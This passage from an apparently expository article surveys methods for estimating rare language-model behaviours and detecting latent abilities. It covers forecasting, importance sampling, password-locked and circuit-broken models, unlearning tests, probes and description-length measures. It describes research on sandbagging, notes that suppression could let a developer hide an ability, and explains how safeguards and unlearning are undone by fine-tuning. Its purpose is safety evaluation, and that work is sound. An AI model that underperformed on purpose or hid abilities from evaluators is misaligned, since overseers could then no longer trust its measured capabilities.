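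A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself raise a false alarm on 63% of the requests. Olmo's figure was lower, so the judge probably did not make mistakes at that rate on every model and request, but it may still have mislabeled some of the rare answers it called harmful. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can make mistakes.

A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is at the other extreme, because it is easy to check and almost impossible to find by luck. The conjecture held that if a map built from polynomials can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in July 2026 that he had found a counterexample with the company's Fable 5 model, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

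The counterexample is a map given by three short polynomials in three variables. To check it, a mathematician first calculates its Jacobian determinant, which is −2 everywhere, so the map can be undone near every point. The mathematician then confirms that three different points all land on (−1/4, 0, 0), which means the map cannot be undone as a whole. Arthur Freitas Ramos and two colleagues checked the example in Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs, and published the result as *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

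A brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the counterexample, according to the mathematician Terence Tao in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. Each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. For polynomials of this degree, the determinant could have more than a thousand coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them have to vanish.

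One verified answer of this kind outweighs any number of earlier failures. But it isn't enough to estimate p, which requires knowing how many attempts failed. It also doesn't show that the model could have done the work alone. Ramos and colleagues note that the announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Drawing millions of samples for every prompt is impractical, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate how often rare events occur from fewer samples. All of these methods replace the missing observations with an assumption about the tail of the distribution, where the rare events lie.

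Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask how dangerous the worst prompt will be when a model receives many more prompts than its developer tested. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. They calculate this for each test prompt and extrapolate the trend in the ten highest values to larger numbers of prompts.

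They expect the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability to fall as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of e^−40 and the riskiest of 1,000 has e^−20, so that a tenfold increase in prompts halves the exponent. If this continues, the riskiest of 10,000 will have e^−10, or about one in 22,000, and the riskiest of a million will have e^−2.5, or about 8%. A developer could predict the danger from the first thousand prompts even though none of them would ever produce the behaviour in practice.

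Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In other tests, they forecast across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of prompts. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses correct answers that are worded differently. In a smaller test, they sampled full answers, looked for a keyword, and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

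The method assumes that the ten riskiest test prompts already follow the pattern of the far tail, and that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. The first assumption fails if a rare kind of prompt works differently from all the test prompts. The second fails when attackers adapt to the model's answers, a case that Jones and colleagues did not study.

### Making the rare event common

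In importance sampling, the researcher instead samples from an altered process in which the event happens often, then corrects for the alteration. The correction weights each success by its probability under the original process divided by its probability under the altered one. A successful answer that is 10,000 times more likely under the altered process therefore counts as one ten-thousandth of a success.

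Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a particular token would be the top output of three very small models, given random inputs from eight specified distributions. The true probabilities, which they found by running more than four billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could make only about 65,000 calls to the model, so direct sampling would almost always have returned zero. Their importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made the target token more likely.

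They compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which does not need to find a single success. In their main version of activation extrapolation, they recorded the model's internal activity on about 65,000 random inputs just before it chose a token. They split each record into two parts, combined every first part with every second part to make over four billion artificial records, and counted how many would have produced the target token. Importance sampling was more accurate overall. On the largest of the three models, the better importance sampling method had an average error score of 1.48, compared with 2.16 for activation extrapolation and 2.62 for a constant guess that stood in for direct sampling.

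Activation extrapolation assumes that the two parts of a record vary independently, and Wu and Hilton found that errors in this assumption limited its accuracy even with many more samples. Importance sampling fails when nobody can find an example of the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. A search would find nothing, so the estimated probability would be zero, but treating the output as random immediately gives a good estimate.

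Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full answers from larger models. They steered a model's internal activity away from refusal, sampled from this less safe version and reweighted the results. They matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. It also assumes that the steered version gives the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. If it seldom produces the kinds that the original gives on rare occasions, a few hundred samples will probably miss them, and the estimate will be too low.

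Another method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to study prompts that make models produce extremely long answers. They kept the prompts that gave the longest answers, generated variations on them, selected again in the same way, and multiplied the proportions that passed each stage. If one prompt in ten passes each stage, six stages reach a probability of one in a million. They needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's weights.

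This works because answer length increases gradually. A task such as guessing a password has no intermediate stages to measure, since it shows no progress until it succeeds. The resulting probability also depends on how the researchers generate prompts. Eshra and colleagues built their prompts from another model's vocabulary and warn that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

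Researchers can also estimate how often a model complies with a harmful request when compliance is too rare to observe. They mix the model's next-token scores with those of a less safe version, measure compliance as they gradually increase the original model's share, and extend the trend to the original alone. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this took up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling to separate requests that the model would sometimes answer from those it refused 100,000 times. The method assumes that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls in a straight line all the way to the original. This held approximately in the tests, but no theory guarantees it, and a bend near the end could make the estimate wrong by a large factor.

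Both this method and importance sampling with a steered model need a version of the model in which the behaviour is common. When safety training suppresses the behaviour, researchers can easily make such a version by weakening the refusals. But there may be no refusal to weaken when a model finds a difficult proof once in a million attempts. A version trained to find the proof more often might use methods that the original hardly ever uses, so its successes would be a poor guide to what the original can do.

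## Hidden, erased and never-taught abilities as test cases

When a search finds no sign of an ability in a model, researchers can check how far to trust that result by running the same search on a model they know has or lacks the ability. They build such models by deliberately hiding an ability, trying to erase knowledge after training, or keeping the relevant text out of the training data.

### Abilities locked behind a password

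In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. They fine-tuned a capable model on strong answers to prompts with the password and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts without it. One 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote code about as badly as the 1-billion-parameter Pythia unless the prompt included the password. Because they had made the better coding ability latent themselves, they knew it was there and could measure how much of it each elicitation method recovered without the password.

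Fine-tuning on correct answers worked very well. For tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a worked answer gives the model more to learn from than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

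Training on demonstrations in one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password. This suggests that the training reversed a general tendency to give weak answers, since a few examples in one subject could hardly have taught the model all the others.

Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, was less dependable. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the coding ability this way but did worse on mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak Pythia model and so seldom produced a correct solution to reward. When they locked a model to output random tokens, reinforcement learning could not recover the ability, although it was still in the weights. An evaluator who used only reinforcement learning would have wrongly concluded that the ability was absent.

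A lock made by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to undo by fine-tuning. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models from scratch on a toy task, with the lock in place from the beginning. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that were locked by fine-tuning, but still only a small amount.

### Which methods recover a hidden ability

*The Elicitation Game* introduced the circuit-broken model, a password-locked model that is harder to unlock. An ordinary password lock trains only the model's output, while circuit breaking also trains its internal activity to differ when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability from both kinds of model, and steering failed on both. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability.

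*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for four such models, two built from Mistral's base model and two from a version trained to follow instructions. The table shows their accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Method | Password-locked, from base model | Password-locked, from instruction-trained model | Circuit-broken, from base model | Circuit-broken, from instruction-trained model |
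|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Prefilling | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Training selected attention heads only | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer for it, here with a phrase that leads into stating the correct option. Prefilling raised the accuracy of the circuit-broken version of the base model to 61%, whereas five solved examples left it near chance. An evaluator who tried only the solved examples would have concluded that this model lacked the knowledge.

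*The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning wherever it is possible, but it did badly on the password-locked models, probably because there was too little data. In a companion experiment on models told to underperform, Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on only four demonstrations, and the results varied widely between runs. One model averaged 77% on a test of school science, with a standard deviation of 32 points. Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred examples to unlock multiple-choice answers, so a handful would probably not do it reliably.

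The last row of the table comes from a method that examines the model's internal activity. An attention head is a small unit in a language model that moves information between tokens. Niyigaba and colleagues looked for heads whose activity became less coordinated with that of related heads when the model underperformed, and then trained only those. They found these heads without using the password. When they switched off the selected heads in a Qwen3 model that had been told to underperform, its MMLU score rose from 27% to 65%. Switching off randomly chosen heads left the score at 27%.

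A model that lacked the knowledge would score about 25% by guessing, so a score far below that, such as 16%, suggests that the model is using its knowledge to avoid the right answer. A score of zero is more ambiguous, because the model may have stopped giving valid answers.

These recovery rates are probably too optimistic for abilities that nobody hid on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues trained each locked model to give strong answers whenever it saw the password, so a strong way of answering was close at hand once the lock gave way. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) similarly warns that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of goals they acquired in training or because of their own reasoning about the situation. (Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test.)

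### Whether unlearning removes knowledge

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. *Position* (2026), a paper about overuse of the term, reserves it for methods whose result is indistinguishable from a model retrained without the unwanted data, even if that makes the model less capable. If a method deliberately preserves an ability that came from that data, the paper classes it as suppression, editing or alignment.

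Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, state a similar condition mathematically. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the model's weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Take the year in which the World Health Organization was founded. If it had been 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different.

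Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test:

1. Collect facts that cannot be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Fine-tune the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The training facts reveal almost nothing about the test facts, so if the model now answers the test questions well, the information must still have been in its weights.

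Researchers tried three unlearning methods on Meta's Llama 3 8B. One trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly, another disrupts its internal activity on such text, and the third trains it on wrong answers. When the unlearned models were retrained, their accuracy on facts learned in pretraining reached at least 88% of that of the original model given the same retraining, so most of the knowledge had only been suppressed.

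The test needs a control because the fine-tuning itself might have taught the model something about the held-out facts. Deeb and Roger therefore invented people with random birth years and gave the same fine-tuning to a model that had never been taught any of them. It reached at most 31.2% on the held-out birth years, not far above guessing. They were less sure that the facts in their other datasets were independent, so fine-tuning on some of those facts could have revealed a little about the others.

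When Deeb and Roger first taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, however, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%. An unlearning method can therefore look effective on recently added facts and still fail on knowledge from pretraining, which is usually what developers want to remove.

A failure to recover the facts would not prove that they were gone. An unlearning method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that recovering some would not help recover the rest. The test is also hard to apply to skills such as coding, because learning some parts of a skill helps with others, whereas facts about dates can be separated into independent groups.

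*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that unlearning methods tend either to leave knowledge that can be revived by emphasising keywords in the prompt, or to damage the model much more widely.

### Knowledge that the model was never taught

Filtering the training data comes closer to producing a model that really lacks a capability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter searched for suspicious keywords and removed 8.4% of pretraining documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests, but much worse on questions about the removed material.

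O'Brien and colleagues tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the subject. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had consistently failed within several hundred. Circuit breaking, used here as a safeguard, quickly lost its effect even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text. That text didn't teach the model about biological threats, so the knowledge must have been there already.

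Always picking the longest option scored 46% on the original multiple-choice benchmark, so it was not a reliable test of knowledge. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model scored each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models performed at chance on it.

When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, models trained on filtered data did well. The models lacked particular facts but could still use them when the prompt supplied them, so whether they had the "capability" depended on whether the test allowed such a passage.

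Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. When they removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models also withstood about ten times as much adversarial fine-tuning as a model that had been trained on medical text and then made to unlearn it.

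Filters still let some material through. Rathi and Radford point to OpenAI's GPT-2, which learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. "Never taught" is therefore a matter of degree, and a filtered model is a good but imperfect approximation of one that lacks the ability.

### What the speed of recovery shows

Hidden knowledge should come back faster than missing knowledge can be learned. Training may be able to restore hidden knowledge just by reversing one general tendency, such as giving wrong answers about biology, but to teach a thousand unrelated facts it has to supply all of them. Researchers can measure the difference in examples, steps or tokens, or in the bits or parameters that training has to change.

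Deeb and Roger point out that how fast a model recovers knowledge means little without a baseline. To judge whether recovery after 500 steps is fast, an evaluator needs to know how long a comparable model would take if it had never had the knowledge. Models trained on filtered data can supply that comparison, but most commercial models have no such counterpart.

A low number of training steps can also mislead if the training examples contain the answers, because the model might have just learned them from those examples. Evidence of suppression is much stronger when the model improves on held-out facts that the training could not have taught, as in Deeb and Roger's test, or when unrelated text restores the knowledge, as in O'Brien and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment.

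Slow recovery is weaker evidence. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on text with medical documents filtered out. During pretraining, they also repeatedly adjusted some of the models to make them worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. They then counted how much medical text each model needed in fine-tuning before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about one billion parameters, the results were:

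| Treatment | Medical text needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual words | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens |

The model with suppression took about 20 times as long to recover as the one with filtering alone, although the same documents had been filtered out of both models' pretraining data. Suppression may have weakened medical knowledge that slipped past the filter, which would explain some of the gap. But it may also have made the weights harder to retrain, and the token count does not separate the two effects. A developer could exploit this ambiguity to hide an ability.

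How long a filtered model takes to catch up also depends on what is measured. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after only 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models remained resistant through 300 million. The studies used different models and subjects, but they also measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its style and vocabulary, whereas answering questions about biological threats requires particular facts.

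An evaluator can therefore treat quick recovery on held-out material as good evidence that an ability is latent. Slow recovery should count as evidence that the ability is absent only if the evaluator has considered whether something is obstructing the training.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also look for knowledge inside the model, without waiting for it to give a right answer. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, or activations, for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a probability. If h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, then

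P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Researchers fit w and b on labeled examples without changing the language model. If the probe then classifies new examples correctly, the activations contain information about the answer.

However, the probe might have learned to do the task itself. For example, if the activations record the two numbers in an addition problem but not their sum, a powerful enough probe could learn to add them and give the right total even though the language model never computed it. Restricting the probe to a weighted sum of the activations reduces this risk but does not remove it.

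In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. In a study of grammar, for example, researchers assign each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears, then train the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in the language model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so the probe can succeed only by learning them itself. If the probe scores 90% on grammar and 85% on the arbitrary labels, the grammar score is weak evidence that the model represents grammar. It would be much stronger evidence if the probe scored only 30% on the arbitrary labels.

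Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested probes on models they had fine-tuned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" did. For example, in the addition task, the model judged a sum correct in Bob's prompts if its first digit was one too high.

They trained probes only on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes usually tracked the truth, whereas a probe that had only learned to predict the model's output would have repeated Bob's mistakes. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, and 75% when the questions were also harder than those used in training. In later layers, probes sometimes followed the wrong answer that the model was about to give.

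Mallen and colleagues also tried probes with random weights, choosing only which end of the scale should count as true. Some of these separated true statements from false ones reasonably well, so researchers need to compare a probe's score with those of random probes as well as with chance.

### Why readable information is not yet a usable ability

Mallen and colleagues' probes classified answers already in the prompt as correct or incorrect. To produce an answer, a model has to carry the information through its later layers and turn it into a sequence of tokens. A probe might detect from a model's activations whether a line of a proof is valid, even if the model could never have written that line.

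Activations can also contain information that has little effect on the output. Two of Mallen and colleagues' probing methods recovered almost the same share of the gap on the harder questions, 68% and 69%. Yet changing the activations along the direction found by one method affected the model's answers far more than changing them along the other's. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

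Reading the activations can overstate how much a model has kept. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that some unlearned models scored 0% on the forgotten material even though their internal representations still allowed the information to be restored. But models retrained without that material also had high restoration rates, because they had inherited useful representations from pretraining. A high restoration rate alone therefore does not show that unlearning failed.

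Probes can also miss knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models treated with one common unlearning method, although cleverly written prompts can still extract the knowledge. The information is in the weights but does not show up in the activations on the prompts the researchers used.

A more demanding test is to change the activations and see whether the model then does the task. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) applied this test throughout the training of small image generators. The training images included large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, but no small blue ones. To draw a small blue circle, a model had to separate colour from size and combine them in a new way.

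With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs could produce small blue circles after about 8,000 training steps, and others failed. When Park and colleagues strengthened the signal for "blue" inside the model, all five runs could produce them from about 6,000 steps. Exaggerating the colour in the prompt worked from about the same point.

Neither method worked before then, so the intervention was bringing out something the model had learned in training rather than supplying the ability by itself. In the terms used here, the ability was absent before about 6,000 steps and latent afterwards, until ordinary prompts began to work, which happened only in some runs. This timing depends on the methods tried, and another intervention might have worked earlier.

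Park and colleagues found a similar gap with photographs of faces. After two million training steps, their model still could not produce a woman wearing a hat, a combination missing from its training data, when prompted normally. It could when they altered its internal activity, and this method's success rate began to rise at around 500,000 steps. Their models and concepts were simple, so it is unclear how often abilities stay hidden this way in large language models.

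Better tools for looking inside models will not reveal every hidden behaviour, because cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, some behaviours can be deliberately hidden so that no efficient test can find them.

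## Measuring whether training elicits or teaches

The number of examples or training steps a model needs to recover an ability is a crude measure, because some examples carry much more information than others. Measuring the information itself would be more direct. A model with a latent ability needs only enough information to pick out the right behaviour from those it already has, which should take few bits. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turned this idea into a quantity that an assessor can compute from ordinary training records.

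### From loss to bits

Developers track a model's errors during fine-tuning with a number called the loss. If the model gives the correct label a probability p, the loss in bits is −log₂ p. The loss is 1 bit when p is 50%, 2 bits when p is 25%, and about half a bit when p is 71%. The loss is also a code length, because it is about the number of bits needed to send someone the correct label using a code based on the model's probabilities, with short codes for likely labels and long ones for unlikely labels.

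Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and have agreed exactly how to train it. Alice has a set of questions with their labels, and Bob has only the questions. Alice wants Bob to end up with the same trained model as hers, but sending the weights could take billions of bits. She sends the labels instead:

1. Alice encodes the first label using the model's current probabilities and sends it.
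2. Bob decodes it with his copy of the model.
3. Both train their copies on that example in the same way, so the copies stay identical.
4. They repeat this for every other label.

The labels take fewer bits to send as the two copies improve. If Alice and Bob then train on the same data several more times, Alice doesn't need to send anything more.

Even the fully trained model would need some bits for each new label, because it still makes errors. Excess description length, or EDL, leaves these out. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, L the final model's average loss on separate test examples, and n the number of training examples. Then

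EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L).

This is the area between the loss curve for the first pass through the data and a line at the final test loss. Donoway and colleagues interpret it as the generalisable information that the training run has written into the model.

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 labeled examples, and both models' loss falls from 2 bits per label to 0.5. One model's loss falls in a straight line over the first 10 examples and then stays level. The other's falls in a straight line over all 1,000.

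| | Falls over 10 examples | Falls over 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on example 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Loss on example 6 | 1.25 bits | 1.99 bits |
| Loss on example 501 | 0.5 bits | 1.25 bits |
| Test loss after training | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Total that Alice sends | about 508 bits | about 1,250 bits |
| EDL | about 8 bits | about 750 bits |

In both models the excess starts at 1.5 bits and averages about half that while it falls, so ten examples contribute about 8 bits and a thousand contribute about 750. The models' EDLs therefore differ about a hundredfold, but an assessor who tested the models only before and after training would see no difference between them.

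The total means little without the improvement that came with it. If training had stopped after 100 examples, the slow model's EDL would also have been about 8 bits, but its test loss would have fallen only to 1.85. Dividing EDL by the number of examples, and repeating the training with datasets of different sizes, separates the two models more clearly:

| Training examples | Fast model, EDL per example | Slow model, EDL per example |
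|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 bits | 0.008 bits |
| 100 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.008 bits | 0.75 bits |

Donoway and colleagues expect elicitation to resemble the fast model, where each additional example adds less. They expect EDL per example to rise at first in teaching, as it does in the slow model.

### How different kinds of learning affect the total

Donoway and colleagues use toy models to show what can raise or lower EDL. In one, the labels are random. With four equally likely labels, each training label takes 2 bits to send. The training labels don't help to predict the test labels, so the final model's test loss is also 2 bits per label, and EDL is zero however long training lasts. But if the model memorises the training labels and becomes overconfident, its test loss rises above 2 bits and EDL can be negative. A low EDL therefore indicates elicitation only if test performance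 has also improved.

A single example can greatly change a model's predictions when it settles which rule applies. Suppose a model gives eight rules equal probability, and for a certain question one rule gives "yes" and the other seven give "no". The model gives "yes" a probability of one eighth, so a "yes" label carries 3 bits of information and eliminates every rule but one. (A "no" would have carried only 0.2 bits, and the average over both outcomes is 0.54. Mutual information can never exceed the label's own uncertainty, so Donoway and colleagues are mistaken when they write that a label can reveal more than that on average.) The benefit can be far larger than 3 bits, since the model now predicts the answer to every later question better. One example could therefore bring out a whole skill, provided that the model already has the skill and is only uncertain about whether to use it.

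Rules that cover rare inputs have the opposite problem. A rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of the questions lowers the average test loss by only π × Δ. If a model learns a rule that saves 2 bits on one question in a hundred, the average loss falls by 0.02 bits, which an assessor could easily miss. To measure a narrow dangerous ability, the assessor needs a test set of questions that depend on it.

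Another toy model shows why EDL per example rises during teaching. Suppose a task depends on K unrelated facts, each example reveals one of them at random, and knowing a fact saves Δ bits on every question about it. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after someone who buys packets at random until they have a full set. After n examples the expected EDL per example is approximately

(KΔ / n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)].

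With 100 facts worth 1 bit each, this is 0.05 bits after 10 examples. It peaks at 0.30 after about 180, when the model has seen about five-sixths of the facts, and drops to 0.10 after 1,000. The first few examples add little because a model that knows only a few of the facts still does badly on most test questions. Late examples repeat facts the model has already seen, so they also add little.

Learning the answer format can disguise this pattern. If every answer has to begin with "The answer is", a model learns that within a few examples, and the loss drops quickly before the model has learned anything about the task. Teaching can then look like elicitation when the dataset is small. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or setting the format in the prompt.

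In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) found that much of a model's improvement came from the format of its answers. They made random changes to the model's weights, kept the versions that scored best on a small sample, and had those versions vote on the answers. The vote of 50 versions was right on 86.7% of 1,319 mathematics problems. On 19.0% of the problems, the original model had also found the right answer but had written it in a form that the strict checker rejected. The vote corrected wrong answers on another 12.3%.

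Even those 12.3% may not all come from experts near the original weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) matched the gains, and in some settings exceeded them, with the same routine of random variation, selection and voting but without perturbing the weights. This result does not rule out useful structure near the original weights.

### What happens in real models

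*Bits That Count*, a study presented at ICML 2026, applied EDL to language models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When training elicited a capability, a few bits in a single example were often enough to produce a large share of the model's best performance. Teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

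Donoway and colleagues preview results from companion experiments on Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, among others. As the datasets grew, EDL per token fell steadily when training elicited a capability and rose at first when training taught one, as the theory predicts. When they shuffled the labels at random, EDL dropped almost to zero.

In their most persuasive experiment, they first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, and then measured how much information it needed for a related target task. The earlier training reduced that amount by a factor of 10 to 100. Because the target task stayed the same, differences in difficulty between tasks could not distort the result, as they could when comparing different tasks.

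### How few parameters are enough

Training very few of the model's parameters also limits the information in an update. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) chose the parameters at random and measured how much of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one could be closed by training only those parameters. If the pretrained model scores 20% and the fully fine-tuned one 80%, a score of 50% closes half the gap.

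Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap closed. The pattern held for several model families and sizes, and for reasoning models. These counts are upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might close as much of the gap with fewer.

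Fine-tuning only 100 parameters cannot teach a model much new knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters could hold 200 bits, or about 25 characters of plain text. The rate comes from models that learned facts in controlled datasets, and it might not apply to so few fine-tuned parameters. But 100 parameters stored as 16-bit numbers cannot hold more than 1,600 bits.

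In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) pushed this much further with reinforcement learning. Their method, TinyLoRA, freezes the original weights and extracts the strongest directions of each weight matrix. A short list of trainable numbers, passed through fixed random matrices, controls how those directions are remixed. All layers can share the same list, so the whole update can have as few as one trainable number.

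Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems, raised its accuracy from 76% to 91% with only 13 trained parameters (26 bytes, or 208 bits). With 120 trained parameters, accuracy reached 95%. The model made four attempts at each of about 7,500 problems in each of three passes, and so received roughly 90,000 right-or-wrong rewards. An update of 208 bits could not store the answers to those problems, so any memorised answers must have been in the original weights.

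Some of this gain may come from formatting. In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues list a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same untrained model, 12 points above their first baseline. They took that score from an earlier study with a different set-up. The second set also includes harder tests, where formatting is less likely to explain the whole gain. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 40.3%, the version with 13 trained parameters 50.1%, and the fully trained model 55.2%. Training 13 parameters therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion.

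The training method made a large difference. When Morris and colleagues fine-tuned the model on written solutions instead, it scored only 83% on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters and 84% with 120. They argue that a written solution contains many details of wording that do not matter, and that the model cannot tell them from the details that do. A reward carries much less information, but all of it is about success. If they are right, measurements based on demonstrations may overstate how much information a model needs to show an ability.

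Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and that training changed only the style, for example by making the answers longer. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, part of the improvement from training 13 parameters may have come from recall of familiar problems. The experiments cover only mathematics.

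*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also uses this method, but to prove limits on how far performance on new problems will fall short of performance in training. This works because a smaller update can memorise less.

### When a small update adds something new

A gain from a tiny update was not necessarily latent, because some new information is very short. For example, a model would not already know a newly invented, arbitrary code that replaces each of the 26 letters with another. Writing down that code takes at most about 88 bits, less than half the size of the 13-parameter update.

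Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained what they call a shift adapter, which adds one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity at each layer. The list is the same for every input, so any difference between the answers to two questions has to come from the original model's processing. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, the shift adapter raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to the frozen weights, reached 74.5%. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the shift adapter had about 40,000 trainable numbers, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA.

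Gröger and colleagues also trained models on a letter cipher and an arbitrary lookup table, whose rules no model could have learned in pretraining. The shift adapter did as well as LoRA on both, because its fixed numbers could store the table. The original model already had the general ability to use a table, but this table was new. They therefore count an ability as already present only if the shift also works on inputs absent from training. For the cipher, the test would have to use letters that the training examples left out.

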